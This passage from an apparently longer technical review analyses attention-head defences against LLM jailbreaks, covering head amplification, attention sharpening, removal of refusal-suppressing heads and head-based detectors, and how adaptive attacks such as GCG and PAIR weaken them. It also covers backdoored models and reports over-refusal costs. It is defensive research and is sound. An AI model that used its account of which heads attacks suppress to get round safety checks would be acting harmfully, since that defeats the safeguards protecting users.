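Swapping the attention made the first three models refuse harmless requests, and holding the MLPs fixed cancelled most of that effect. The swap did not affect Qwen3.5. The same test also had little effect on the behaviour of Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 when run after a passage of reasoning, so the account has causal support only in some models and modes.

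Fixing any later component might cancel an upstream change, so Weng and colleagues added a control on 50 fresh prompt pairs. Fixing the MLPs removed 26.5% of the shift in RES in Llama-3.1, 79.4% in Qwen3 and 82.8% in Gemma-4. Fixing the attention blocks at the same depths removed 19.2% in Gemma-4 and increased the shift in the other two models. A second control fixed a random set of later MLPs. In Gemma-4, when harmful attention was put into harmless runs, the random set removed 73.5% of the shift and the chosen set removed 82.3%. In Qwen3, the random set removed 30.4% and the chosen set 65.4%. Refusal writing in Gemma-4 therefore seems to involve MLPs across many later layers.

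When Weng and colleagues replaced their list of refusal words with three others, their conclusion that MLPs write the refusal held in eleven of twelve combinations of model and list. Their finding that the writing happens late is less secure. They gave base and chat versions of six models the same text without the chat format. The chat version's MLPs wrote more refusal in all six pairs, but the share written in the last quarter of the layers was higher than in the base version in only two.

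### What this implies for scaling heads only

Weng and colleagues swapped the output of whole attention blocks and did not scale any heads, so their results bear indirectly on head-only defences. If the account is right, doubling the detection heads strengthens a signal that still has to pass through the MLPs, so the MLPs' response limits the gain. The results of Chu and colleagues are consistent with this in five of six models, where strengthening recognition and writing together did much better under ADV-LLM than strengthening heads alone. LLaMA-3 is again the exception. In the 50-pair control, fixing the MLPs cancelled the least in its close relative Llama-3.1, which suggests that refusal in these models depends less on those MLPs.

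Doubling the output of refusal heads works, although attention as a whole appears to contribute little to refusal. Weng and colleagues sum the outputs of all the heads in a layer, which hides a few helpful heads among others that oppose them. Across the layers of the chat models, the attention blocks that push away from refusal outweigh those that push towards it by a ratio of 1.2, compared with 0.32 for MLP blocks. Scaling up every attention block would therefore probably weaken refusals on balance, so a defender has to pick individual heads. A refusal head may also act by changing the input to later MLPs. Measuring only its immediate effect on the next token would miss this.

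The best stage to amplify may depend on the attack. In three models, Weng and colleagues found that PAIR and AutoDAN prompts still produced a fairly strong recognition signal but a weak refusal-writing signal. ReNeLLM, an attack that wraps a harmful request inside another task, produced weak signals at both stages and succeeded most often. Amplifying neurons might restore refusals against PAIR and AutoDAN, but ReNeLLM leaves little signal to amplify. Harmless requests that the models wrongly refused produced stronger recognition signals than those they answered, and usually stronger writing signals too, so amplifying either stage is likely to increase over-refusal.

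In six reasoning models, the MLPs contributed little to refusal throughout the reasoning text, and their contribution jumped just before the first word of the visible answer. A fixed weight edit scales the neurons at every token, so during the long reasoning text it mostly amplifies whatever else they do. Scaling them only at the start of the answer would avoid this but would have to be done at runtime.

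## What else can be done with the same heads besides scaling them up?

Besides scaling up the heads that matter for refusal, researchers have moved a head's output towards the value it has when the model refuses, changed which tokens heads attend to, and removed heads that work against refusal. One group uses the heads, unchanged, to detect harmful requests. Some of these methods can deal with heads that attend to the wrong tokens, which scaling can't fix. The published results don't show which method works best, because the studies use different models, attacks and judges.

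### Moving a head towards its refusing value

The method closest to amplification comes from Arai, Shibahara and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Defense in LLM via Attention Head Analysis and Selective Intervention*. They take a harmful prompt that the model refuses and an adversarial version that it answers, and compare the heads' activations on the two. They then interpolate the most influential heads between the two cases, which in its simplest form means

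$$\tilde o = (1-\lambda)\,o + \lambda\,\bar o_{\text{refuse}}$$

Here $o$ is the head's current output, $\bar o_{\text{refuse}}$ is its output when the model refuses, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far to move. A defender never sees the plain version of an incoming jailbreak, so $\bar o_{\text{refuse}}$ must be computed beforehand from other prompts, for instance as an average over refused ones.

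The invented numbers below give a head's output along the refusal direction before and after doubling or interpolation. The refusing value is 0.6 and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

| Prompt (invented) | Unchanged | Doubled | Moved halfway to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Jailbroken, head weakened | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Jailbroken, head reversed | −0.20 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
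| Harmless | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.28 |

If an attack makes a head write against refusal, interpolation moves the head's output back toward its usual refusing value, whereas doubling strengthens the attack's effect. Interpolation also can't push a head past that value, so it should carry less risk of the collapse that follows too much amplification. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that the formula shrinks the head's own output and adds a fixed vector, $\lambda\,\bar o_{\text{refuse}}$, on every prompt, including harmless ones.

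In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the method cut the average attack success rate from 39.3% to 1.1% across attacks that included GCG and AutoDAN. Arai and colleagues report no loss of response quality, and the method needs no additional training.

### A head that attends to the wrong tokens

Before the output projection, a head's result is a weighted sum over the tokens it can see:

$$z = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the head's attention weight on token $i$, and $v_i$ is that token's value vector. Multiplying $z$ by $\alpha$ scales every term equally, so the harmful word's contribution relative to the rest of the prompt stays the same.

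Suppose a head gives "bomb" 30% of its attention on a plain harmful prompt, and an adversarial suffix cuts this to 5%.

| Case (invented) | Weight on the harmful word | Weight on everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful prompt | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| With suffix | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| With suffix, output doubled | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| With suffix, output × 6 | 0.30 | 5.70 |
| With suffix, attention to the harmful word × 5, then renormalised | 0.21 | 0.79 |

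Scaling the head by 6 restores the harmful word's contribution, but it also multiplies the suffix's contribution by six. Redirecting the head's attention to the harmful word recovers most of the signal while the attention weights still sum to 1. Obidov and colleagues' query-dependent factors can't correct the balance between the word and the suffix at a given position either, because they also scale the head's output without changing its direction.

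This limit matters only if attacks move attention away from the harmful words. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured this in Gemma2-9B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. For each head, they added up the attention from the last token of the prompt to the harmful request, then divided the total with the jailbreak text by the total without it. If 20% of a head's attention goes to the request in a plain prompt and 6% in a jailbroken one, the ratio is 0.3.

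GCG ran for 2,000 steps on 100 harmful requests, with a 60-token suffix. In Gemma2, the median ratio over all heads was about 0.8 at the start of the attack and about 0.3 at the end. Adding an unoptimised suffix therefore reduces attention to the request by about a fifth, and optimising the suffix reduces it much further. The other three models showed the same pattern.

AutoDAN and many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with invented dialogues where an assistant complies, don't build a suffix step by step. So Hu and colleagues took finished jailbreaks and replaced 12.5% to 100% of the added text with the letter "x". The more of the jailbreak they left intact, the more often it succeeded and the less attention the harmful request received.

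This is a correlation, since masking the text also changes everything else about the prompt. The drift also varies across heads. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* reports that attacks suppress certain heads, mostly in early layers, while some heads in the middle layers stay active even when the attack succeeds. Scaling therefore has a signal to amplify in those middle-layer heads and much less in the suppressed ones.

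### Sharpening attention

Hu and colleagues turned their finding into a defence called Attention Sharpening. It divides the raw attention scores for the prompt tokens by a temperature $T$ below 1 before the softmax, which has the same effect as raising each attention weight to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

$$a_i' = A\,\frac{a_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j a_j^{1/T}}$$

$A$ is the head's total attention to the prompt, which the method keeps constant. The method applies the change in every head, so it doesn't need to search for safety heads.

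Sharpening gives more attention to the tokens that already have the most. If three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. A harmful word would therefore gain attention if it were the first token but lose some if it were the second.

Hu and colleagues argue that the attack fails whether attention concentrates on the request or on the jailbreak text. In the first case the model refuses, and in the second it loses track of the request and writes something harmless. The attack success rate doesn't show which of these happened, but a model that loses track of jailbreak requests may also lose track of ordinary ones.

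For the main test, they collected jailbreaks that had already worked on the undefended models, so the attack success rate started at 100% by design. Sharpening lowered the average to 51%, with large differences between models:

| Model | Attack success with sharpening | Win rate on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 79.5 → 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 79.1 → 76.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 47% | 86.8 → 84.4% |
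| Gemma2-9B | 28% | 87.1 → 84.4% |

The win rate is how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to an older OpenAI model's on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. It fell by 2.4 points on average. Hu and colleagues did not compare the defences on over-refusal.

Choosing prompts that had already succeeded may exaggerate the gain. The models sample their answers at random, so some of these prompts would probably fail on a second try without any defence.

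Token Highlighter, which shrinks the embeddings of the tokens that seem to drive a jailbreak, did slightly better on both average attack success rate (48%) and average win rate (0.2 points below the undefended models). But sharpening adds no computation, whereas Token Highlighter needs gradients. Sharpening also kept some of its benefit when GCG optimised suffixes against the sharpened models. At a temperature of 0.2, 23% of attacks succeeded on average, compared with 42% without the defence.

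### Pointing heads at the request

Li, Jiang and Wei (2025), in *DETAM*, redirect attention more precisely. They have to find the user's real request in each prompt, but they change only some of the heads. The method has four steps:

1. Run jailbreak prompts through the model and separate those it refused from those it answered. For each head, measure the average attention per token to the request, $A(P)$, and to the attack text, $A(T)$, and compute $S = (A(P)-A(T))/A(P)$.
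2. Subtract the head's average $S$ on the answered prompts from its average on the refused ones. Heads with a large difference are the sensitive heads.
3. For each new prompt, ask the model to state the user's hidden intention in 20 tokens, and find the matching part of the prompt.
4. In the sensitive heads, increase the attention to that part by a factor of 5 while the model generates the first few tokens of its answer, where refusals usually begin.

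In an invented example of steps 1 and 2, a head gives each request token 4% of its attention and each attack token 2% when the model refuses, so $S$ is 0.5. When the jailbreak works, the head gives them 2% and 3%, so $S$ is −0.5. The difference of 1.0 is far above LLaMA-2's threshold of 0.1.

The paper describes the method inconsistently in two places. The selected heads have a difference below −0.1 in one passage and above 0.1 in another. The positive threshold fits the explanation, since it picks heads that attend more to the request when the defence holds. The published formula also multiplies entries of the attention mask by 5, which would change nothing in a standard mask, where entries are 0 for visible tokens and minus infinity for hidden ones. The text instead describes boosting the attention weights and renormalising them, which would work.

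The defence was tested on 100 harmful requests under each of five attacks, including GCG and ReNeLLM. The attack success rate, measured by keyword matching, fell from 46.0% to 1.2% in LLaMA-2-7B and from 81.8% to 4.0% in Vicuna-13B. With GPT-4o as the judge, it fell from 31.8% to 0.8% in LLaMA and from 61.6% to 2.2% in Vicuna. The defence was weaker against 200 prompts modelled on real users' jailbreaks, where Vicuna's rate by keyword matching fell only from 76.5% to 26.5%.

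Unlike larger scaling factors, a stronger boost does not cause the model to collapse. The attack success rate in LLaMA-2 fell quickly as the boost factor rose from 1 to 5, then levelled off. This is expected because a head's attention weights always add up to 1, so even the strongest boost can only move all of its attention onto the request. Changing too many heads did make the model write incoherent text, which keyword matching counted as successful attacks.

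The choice of heads explains only part of the gain. Li, Jiang and Wei took the sensitive heads from LLaMA-2 and used them unchanged in Llama-3-8B. The success rate of an attack that searches at random for a suffix fell from 96% to 4%. With randomly chosen heads it fell to 22%, which is four-fifths of the same reduction. Much of the benefit seems to come from finding and emphasising the request, whichever heads are used.

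The main drawback is over-refusal. With the defence, LLaMA-2 refused 66.4% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 32.0%. On OR-Bench's hard prompts the refusal rate fell from 92.3% to 85.7%, but the unmodified model already refused almost all of them. The share of prompts on which the model followed every formatting instruction fell from 29.4% to 26.6%. Asking the model for the user's intention also doubles the inference time, though a small separate model could do that step with less compute.

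Li, Jiang and Wei also tested backdoored models, which are trained or edited to comply whenever a trigger phrase appears. In a poisoned LLaMA-2, the defence cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to 8%.

### Removing heads that work against refusal

Refusals can also fail because some heads suppress them, and reasoning models are the clearest example. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* reports that many poorly aligned reasoning models recognise a harmful request while reasoning but still comply.

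The researchers trained a linear probe on the final layer's residual stream to predict whether the model would refuse. In the poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal rose during the reasoning, levelled off, and then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens, the fixed template that ends the reasoning. Better-aligned reasoning models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

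To find the cause, the researchers ran the probe on each head's output separately at the drop. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. The researchers removed these "refusal suppression heads" by multiplying their outputs by 0, while rescaling the result to keep its length stable. Removing 3% brought the attack success rate below 10%. Without intervention, the two models in the main results table, distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 and 8 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to about 31% and 32% of JailbreakBench requests.

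It isn't clear what the 3% refers to. The abstract describes it as 3% of the suppression heads, which might be a single head. The experimental section describes 1%, 3% and 10% as thresholds for deciding which heads count as suppression heads, which suggests 3% of all heads, or about 31 in a model with 1,024. The second reading is more plausible. The researchers used the 10% threshold only to measure the probe's output, not to generate answers, because removing many heads can badly degrade the text.

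The probe may partly detect harmful topics instead of an intention to refuse, because its refusal examples came from the harmful requests in AdvBench and its other examples came from ordinary conversations. The drop in harmful answers after the heads were removed is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on whether the probe detects refusal.

Amplification alone is a poor fit when the model already has a strong refusal signal and a few late heads cancel it. A defender can turn up the signal until it outweighs those heads, or just turn the heads off. The learned scaling that Park and colleagues apply to jailbreak-linked heads probably also works by attenuating them.

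The researchers don't recommend removal as a practical defence because a head's output also serves other tasks, later components may compensate for the loss, and standard software doesn't support such edits. They prefer to fine-tune on the examples where the drop is largest. Fine-tuning on 700 of about 40,000 examples cut the two models' attack success rates on JailbreakBench to 3% and 5%, and lowered their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a point.

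### Reading heads without changing them

Song, Xie and Yin (2026), in *AISA*, use the heads only as sensors. They trained a separate linear classifier on each head's output at the last prompt token, just before the model starts to answer, to predict whether the prompt is harmful. They kept the 16 heads with the highest validation accuracy and averaged the predictions into one risk score:

$$q = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{h} \sigma(w_h^{\top} z_h + b_h)$$

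Here $z_h$ is the head's output before the output projection, $w_h$ and $b_h$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps its input to a number between 0 and 1. In Llama3.1-8B, this takes $16 \times 129 = 2{,}064$ learned parameters.

The method then uses the risk score to adjust the probabilities of the next tokens. Below 0.4, the model answers normally. Between 0.4 and 0.85, the method shifts probability towards a standard refusal, and the shift grows with the score. Above 0.85, it forces the refusal.

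Used as a detector, the score from Llama3.1-8B averaged 91.9% accuracy over 13 datasets, about the same as GPT-5-mini's 92.0%. It was 98.9% accurate on algorithmic jailbreaks, but the training data included the same nine kinds. On AEGIS-2, a safety dataset that wasn't in the training data, it reached 72.2%, compared with 79.9% for GPT-5-mini.

Song and colleagues tested the defence on models that developers had tuned to be less safe. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, here on a scale from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full help with the harmful request. The defence lowered an uncensored Mistral-7B's score from 3.07 to 1.05 on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Results were less consistent on their own mixed test set, where an uncensored Llama-2-7B went from 2.51 to 1.99, while its ordinary chat version scored 1.23 without any defence.

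The defence has almost no effect on ordinary tasks. Llama3.1-8B scored 71.44% on MMLU with and without it, and its scores on three other benchmarks changed by 0.03 points or less. The model processes a prompt that scores below 0.4 exactly as it would without the defence, whereas amplifying heads changes the computation at least slightly on every prompt. The threshold matters for prompts that look harmful. Llama3.1-8B wrongly refused 14 harmless XSTest prompts with the lower limit at 0.4, and 47 with it at 0.15.

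A detector of this kind works only if the jailbreak leaves a trace in the heads it monitors. The selected heads are mostly in the middle layers, where *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* found heads that stay active during successful attacks. Song and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know which defence is running, so their results don't show whether someone could deliberately erase the trace.

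A defender could also combine the approaches by amplifying safety heads only when the risk score is high. This would avoid most of the loss in general ability that fixed amplification causes on harmless prompts, though the loss would remain on those that resemble harmful ones.

### Why the results can't be ranked

The table gives one main result for each method. The first four are attack success rates, and the last is a StrongREJECT score.

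| What changes | Model | Main result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head output moves towards its refusing value | Llama-2-7B | 39.3 → 1.1% | No loss of response quality |
| All heads' attention sharpened | Four models, 7B to 9B | 100 → 51% | Win rate down 2.4 points |
| Sensitive heads pointed at the request | Llama-2-7B | 46.0 → 1.2% | XSTest over-refusal 32.0 → 66.4%, time doubled |
| Suppression heads removed | Distilled reasoning models | About 32 → below 10% | Text may collapse if too many go |
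| Heads read, next-token probabilities adjusted | Uncensored Mistral-7B | 3.07 → 1.05 | Benchmarks unchanged |

Baseline attack success rates differ between studies even for the same undefended model. On Llama-2-7B, GCG succeeded for 14% of requests in the tests by Li, Jiang and Wei, who used Meta's long safety prompt and 500 optimisation steps, and for 45% in the main experiment by Chu and colleagues, who used 1,000 steps.

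Results for the same defence vary between studies as much as baselines do. Three of these studies tested SmoothLLM, using 6, 10 and 20 altered copies of each prompt. The share of attacks that still succeeded was 3% for GCG attacks on the three models that Chu and colleagues tested, 31% for five kinds of attack on LLaMA-2 in the tests by Li, Jiang and Wei, and 29% for the preselected jailbreaks that Hu and colleagues used. The gap between these results is larger than most of the gaps between the methods in the table. Neither Li, Jiang and Wei nor Hu and colleagues included amplified heads among their baselines.

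## Do the gains hold against attackers who adapt?

Amplified models keep much of their extra safety when attackers build new jailbreaks against them, but the gains are smaller than in the usual tests, which reuse jailbreaks that worked on the original model. When Chu and colleagues built new GCG suffixes against their edited models, about three-fifths of the gain remained. In a similar test by Obidov and colleagues, about three-quarters remained. Some of the weaker models stayed easy to jailbreak.

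### What the attacker can do

Obidov and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model's architecture and all its weights and can use them to design prompts. But the defender hosts the model, so the attacker can only send it prompts and can't change it.

Amplification offers little protection when users can download the weights, since they can reverse the edit. If the model is hosted, the protection depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who has only the original open model can build an adversarial suffix for it and hope that it also works on the amplified one. Tests that reuse old jailbreaks measure this case. An attacker who has a copy of the amplified model can optimise against it directly.

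A defender can't safely assume that attackers lack such a copy. Chu and colleagues have published their code, and their method needs only 51 pairs of prompts and a few standard scaling factors, so an attacker could rebuild a close approximation from the original model. Even an attacker without the weights can run PAIR, which needs only the model's replies. The adaptive tests are therefore a better measure of how much protection amplification gives.

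### Why doubling is not enough

Suppose a safety head writes 0.6 along the refusal direction on a plain harmful prompt, and an attack cuts this to 0.1. Doubling the head's output raises it only to 0.2. Restoring 0.6 would take a factor of 6, but most models in the fixed-factor experiments collapsed at a factor of 3 or 4 when researchers scaled 3% of the heads.

If an attack leaves a fraction $f$ of a head's output, scaling by $\alpha$ fully restores the output only if $\alpha f \geq 1$. Doubling can therefore offset attacks that remove up to half of the output, but an attacker who adapts can keep optimising until the attack removes more.

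As an invented example, suppose that the model refuses whenever its refusal signal exceeds 0.3, and that the scaled heads supply the whole signal.

| Scaling factor | Signal on a plain harmful prompt | Share of the signal that an attack must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 75% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 83% |
| 4 | 2.4 | 88% |

A suffix that removes 60% of the safety signal leaves 0.24 in the original model, which answers, and 0.48 in the model with that signal doubled, which refuses. A researcher who only reuses this suffix would count the defence as a success. But an attacker who keeps improving the suffix until it removes 80% reduces the doubled model's signal to 0.24 and gets an answer. Amplification makes the attack harder, but each further increase in the amplification factor helps less than the one before.

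Now suppose that unscaled components add another 0.2 to the signal. If an attack reduces the scaled heads' contribution to zero, the signal is 0.2 regardless of the scaling factor. If the attack makes their contribution negative, pushing against refusal, a larger factor lowers the signal further.

### Different attacks weaken different heads

Huang and colleagues measured how much real jailbreaks lower the output of safety heads. They compared the total output of the eight heads with the highest RDSHA scores on plain harmful prompts and on jailbreak prompts. The attacks were SI-GCG, two versions of AutoDAN and an attack that finds a suffix by random search. Every attack lowered the total in Llama-2, and the three other models showed similar results.

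The attacks weakened different heads. The random-search attack removed almost all the output of head 12.1, one of the four heads that ranked in the top 50 on every harmful prompt, while the score of head 16.15 rose. This is a problem for a defender who amplifies a fixed list of heads, since doubling head 12.1 may help against one attack and do almost nothing against another. Park and colleagues similarly found that the lists of heads behind three jailbreaks barely overlapped.

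The size of the fall is uncertain because it is unclear whether Huang and colleagues reselected the eight heads for each jailbreak prompt. If they selected them only on the plain prompt, the total would tend to fall on any other prompt, because the selection favours heads that scored unusually high on the plain one. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole fall, though, since Arditi and colleagues found that an optimised suffix lowered the refusal signal and a random suffix of the same length did not.

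### Heads that attacks suppress and heads that keep firing

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* sorts heads by how they change when a jailbreak succeeds. The researchers took the refusal direction at a middle layer (layer 12 in Llama-3-8B and layer 14 in Llama-2-7B) and traced it back through the earlier layers to estimate how much each head contributes to it. They then scored the heads on three sets of prompts: harmless instructions, harmful requests that the model refused, and jailbroken versions of the same requests that it answered. Of about 10,000 attempts with attacks that included GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, only 378 qualified for the third set in Llama-2 and 176 in Llama-3.

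They compared the sets by how much a head's scores overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. A head responds to harm if its scores on harmless and harmful prompts overlap by less than 0.5. If such a head's scores on refused and jailbroken prompts also overlap by less than 0.5, the attack has changed its behaviour. The head is then either suppressed or strengthened, depending on the direction of the change.

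| Model | Heads analysed | Suppressed by attacks | Little changed | Strengthened by attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 416 | 21 | 80 | 17 |
| Llama-2-7B | 480 | 20 | 43 | 19 |

About 20 heads in each model lose their signal, and three to five times as many keep or strengthen it. More than 60% of the suppressed heads are in layers 0 to 3, while most of the strengthened heads are in layers 5 to 12.

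To find the cause, the researchers split each head's score into the part from the harmful request and the part from the attacker's added text. The request contributed about equally to suppressed and strengthened heads, but the added text lowered the scores of suppressed heads by a median of about 1.5 standard deviations and raised those of strengthened heads by about the same amount.

Losing the suppressed heads is enough to break refusal. They include the eight heads the researchers used to break Llama-3's refusals. In Llama-2, pushing eight suppressed heads against refusal produced harmful answers to 81.6% of plain harmful prompts, compared with 10.2% when 20 random heads were pushed the same way.

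### Which heads should a defender amplify?

The suppressed heads are poor candidates for amplification, even though refusal depends on them. Their output is strong on plain harmful prompts, which the model already refuses, and weak on the jailbreaks where the defender needs them. If an attack makes such a head push against refusal, doubling the head's output strengthens the attack. We can't tell from the scores how often this happens, because they measure each head relative to its usual output on harmless prompts.

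Persistent heads, the ones that attacks leave unchanged or strengthen, still have a signal to double. But the model answered every prompt in the jailbroken set while these heads were active. Doubling their signal might restore refusals if the signal was too weak, but it would achieve little if the later layers don't turn that signal into a refusal. The paper's main experiments don't settle which is true. Removing the strengthened heads lowered the average activity of middle-layer heads under attack by 18% in Llama-2 and 14% in Llama-3, but the researchers did not check whether this affected refusals, and they did not amplify the heads.

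Some of the strengthened heads may be responding to the attack text itself. The harmless prompts used for comparison were ordinary instructions, without the role-play or strange suffixes that jailbreaks contain. A head that reacts to such additions in any prompt would therefore look persistent, and amplifying it could make the model refuse harmless prompts that contain them.

Persistence may also disappear once attackers adapt. The attacks in this study did not need to suppress the persistent heads, because suppressing the others was enough. If a defender amplified the persistent heads until they could cause a refusal, attackers would have a reason to suppress them too.

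The methods for choosing heads to amplify mostly don't make this distinction. Chu and colleagues score detection heads and refusal heads on pairs of prompts without jailbreaks. They find the detection heads mainly in the early and middle layers, so their list may include both suppressed and persistent heads. Comparing the two lists in Llama-2-7B would be a small experiment, since both groups studied that model.

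*Robust Harmful Features* uses the persistent signals to detect harmful prompts instead. Its detector needs no training and combines many components that respond to harm. With Llama-3-8B, it averaged 0.888 over ten datasets on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.880 for WildGuard, a dedicated safety classifier. With Llama-2-7B, it averaged only 0.752. These datasets contain existing jailbreaks, so the results are weak evidence of how the detector would handle prompts optimised to fool it.

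### New attacks on models with fixed edits

Chu and colleagues reran GCG on each model after applying CBSE, their permanent weight edit, so the optimiser worked with the scaled weights. They also tested PAIR, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writing the prompts, and a version of AutoDAN.

The table gives the share of safe answers. For comparison, the third column shows each model's best result in the main experiment, where the suffixes came from attacks on the original model. The PAIR and AutoDAN columns show this share before and after the edit.

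| Model | Original, GCG | CBSE, old GCG suffixes | CBSE, new GCG suffixes | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 77 | 99 | 98 | 94 → 96 | 99 → 99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 53 | 95 | 87 | 86 → 94 | 99 → 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 36 | 87 | 62 | 2 → 34 | 3 → 70 |
| Guanaco-7B | 10 | 45 | 18 | 0 → 6 | 2 → 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30 | 89 | 70 | 4 → 20 | 4 → 93 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53 | 100 | 89 | 48 → 94 | 82 → 100 |
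| Average | 43.2 | 85.8 | 70.7 | 39 → 57 | 48 → 81 |

All six models are safer after the edit, even against new GCG suffixes. But the average is 15 points lower than with the old suffixes, and Mistral drops by 25 points and Guanaco by 27. Guanaco's gain over the original is only 8 points. If the test used 100 prompts, as several others in the paper did, a difference that small could be due to chance.

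The gap is even larger compared with the test that Chu and colleagues repeated with five random seeds, where the edited Mistral scored 95% and the edited Guanaco 54%. They don't specify which model they built those suffixes against, but they almost certainly used the original models, because the scores are close to the main experiment's and far above the 62% and 18% in the table.

The paper's introduction gives an average of 69.7% after the edit, but the figures in its table average 70.7%. The difference comes from Qwen3, which scores 89% in the main results for the new suffixes and 83% in a later comparison of two judges. The other five figures are the same in both places, and using 83% for Qwen3 gives 69.7%. With Claude as the judge instead of Llama Guard, the edit raises the average from 46.2% to 68.2%, a gain of 22 points instead of 26.5.

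Chu and colleagues write that CBSE "consistently neutralizes" PAIR's attacks. This is fair for the two LLaMA models and Qwen3, but PAIR still succeeds on 66% of requests in the edited Mistral, 80% in Qwen2.5 and 94% in Guanaco. This may be partly because PAIR prompts, as Weng and colleagues found, leave a model's recognition of harm fairly strong but its push towards refusal weak, and doubling a weak push adds little.

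The AutoDAN results look much better, especially for Qwen2.5, where the safety rate rises from 4% to 93%. Chu and colleagues present this as an adaptive test but don't say whether they evolved the prompts again for each edited model. If they reused prompts evolved against the original models, this was one of the easier tests.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of scaling heads, since the edits to most of the models also scale neurons. LLaMA-3 is the most likely exception, because its best result in the main experiment came from heads alone. Its resistance also fell the least under new suffixes, from 99% to 98%, but the original model already resisted 77% of GCG attacks.

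### New attacks on AttentionSwitch

AttentionSwitch scales only attention heads, and learns which ones to scale and by how much. Obidov and colleagues tested it by running GCG and PAIR against the defended model, with 235 harmful requests for each attack. Its training data consisted of 15 plain harmful prompts and 15 harmless ones, with no jailbreaks.

The best comparison uses the same training set but tests on jailbreaks that the researchers did not rebuild for the defended model. The undefended models have identical scores in both tests, which suggests that these prompts came from attacks on the undefended models. The table shows the share of attacks each model rejected.

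| Model | GCG: no defence | GCG: old prompts | GCG: new prompts | PAIR: no defence | PAIR: old prompts | PAIR: new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.6% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 71.5% | 98.3% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 58.3% | 92.8% | 71.5% | 37.9% | 84.7% | 72.3% |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | 35.3% | 94.5% | 87.7% | 30.2% | 89.4% | 75.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71.9% | 95.3% | 90.2% | 47.2% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
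| Gemma-3-27B | 91.5% | 97.4% | 97.0% | 57.9% | 97.4% | 89.4% |
| Average | 69.5% | 95.6% | 88.9% | 48.9% | 93.8% | 81.5% |

The defended models rejected more attacks than the undefended ones in all ten comparisons. The average rejection rate across both attacks rose from 59.2% to 85.23%, so the share of successful attacks fell by almost two-thirds. OpenChat, the weakest model without the defense, gained 52 percentage points under GCG.

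In some cases, the gains are much smaller when attackers adapt. In DeepSeek under GCG, the rejection rate rose only from 58.30% to 71.49%, compared with 92.8% on the old prompts. In Llama-3.1 under PAIR, the gain fell from 27 points to 7. With 235 requests per test, the 7-point gain is less than two standard errors, so the defence may have no real effect there.

The other defences also did worse against adaptive attacks. DDPO, which adds a trained vector at one layer, averaged 79.45%, and ASGuard, the other learned scaling method, averaged 65.70%. After training on a mixture of attacks, DDPO and AttentionSwitch were less than a point apart on the old prompts. AttentionSwitch led by nearly 6 points under adaptive attack, which is better evidence for it than the headline results. DDPO was slightly ahead only on Gemma under GCG.

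The apparent strength of CBSE and AttentionSwitch against GCG is unlikely to come simply from blocking the gradients that the attack needs. In CBSE, the factor is a constant in the weights. In AttentionSwitch, the function that sets the factor flattens out at its extremes, so the factor may stop responding to small changes in the prompt. But the gradient still flows through the head's output, which the factor multiplies.

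Unlike a fixed factor, AttentionSwitch's factor depends on the head's query vector, and therefore on the prompt, so an attacker could in principle find a prompt that turns a refusal head down to a fifth of its normal output. GCG could exploit this weakness in the adaptive tests, since it optimises through the scaling function. Obidov and colleagues don't report how the factors change during an attack, so it is unclear whether the weakness contributed to the DeepSeek result.

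### How hard did the attackers try?

The figures in both papers come from limited attacks. Chu and colleagues describe running GCG for 1,000 steps with one suffix per request. Neither paper shows how the success rate grows with more steps, so amplification may only delay some attacks. Plotting the success rate against steps would show whether the defended model's rate levels off below the original model's or eventually reaches it.

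A real attacker can also try again. If 15% of new attempts succeed and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes five attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not fully independent, because some requests are harder to jailbreak than others, so the true figure would be lower. A company that hosts the model can limit repeated attempts, for instance by closing accounts, but that protection is separate from scaling the heads.

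ADV-LLM, a language model tuned to write suffixes, was the strongest attack in the fixed-factor experiments and left the unmodified models only 9% safe on average. Chu and colleagues tested it with suffixes built for the original models and did not report an adaptive version tuned against the edited ones.

Neither paper tests an attack that targets the scaled heads. GCG optimises a suffix to make the model begin a compliant answer, and it suppresses safety heads only when doing so helps. An attack that also tried to suppress the defender's chosen heads would be a harder test. Amplification may make the model more vulnerable to such an attack in one respect, because it increases the model's dependence on those heads. In the invented example with 0.2 from unscaled components, the chosen heads supply 0.6 of 0.8, or 75% of the signal. After doubling, they supply 1.2 of 1.4, or 86%. Huang and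 colleagues try to reduce this kind of concentration through training.

### Conditions that the tests leave out

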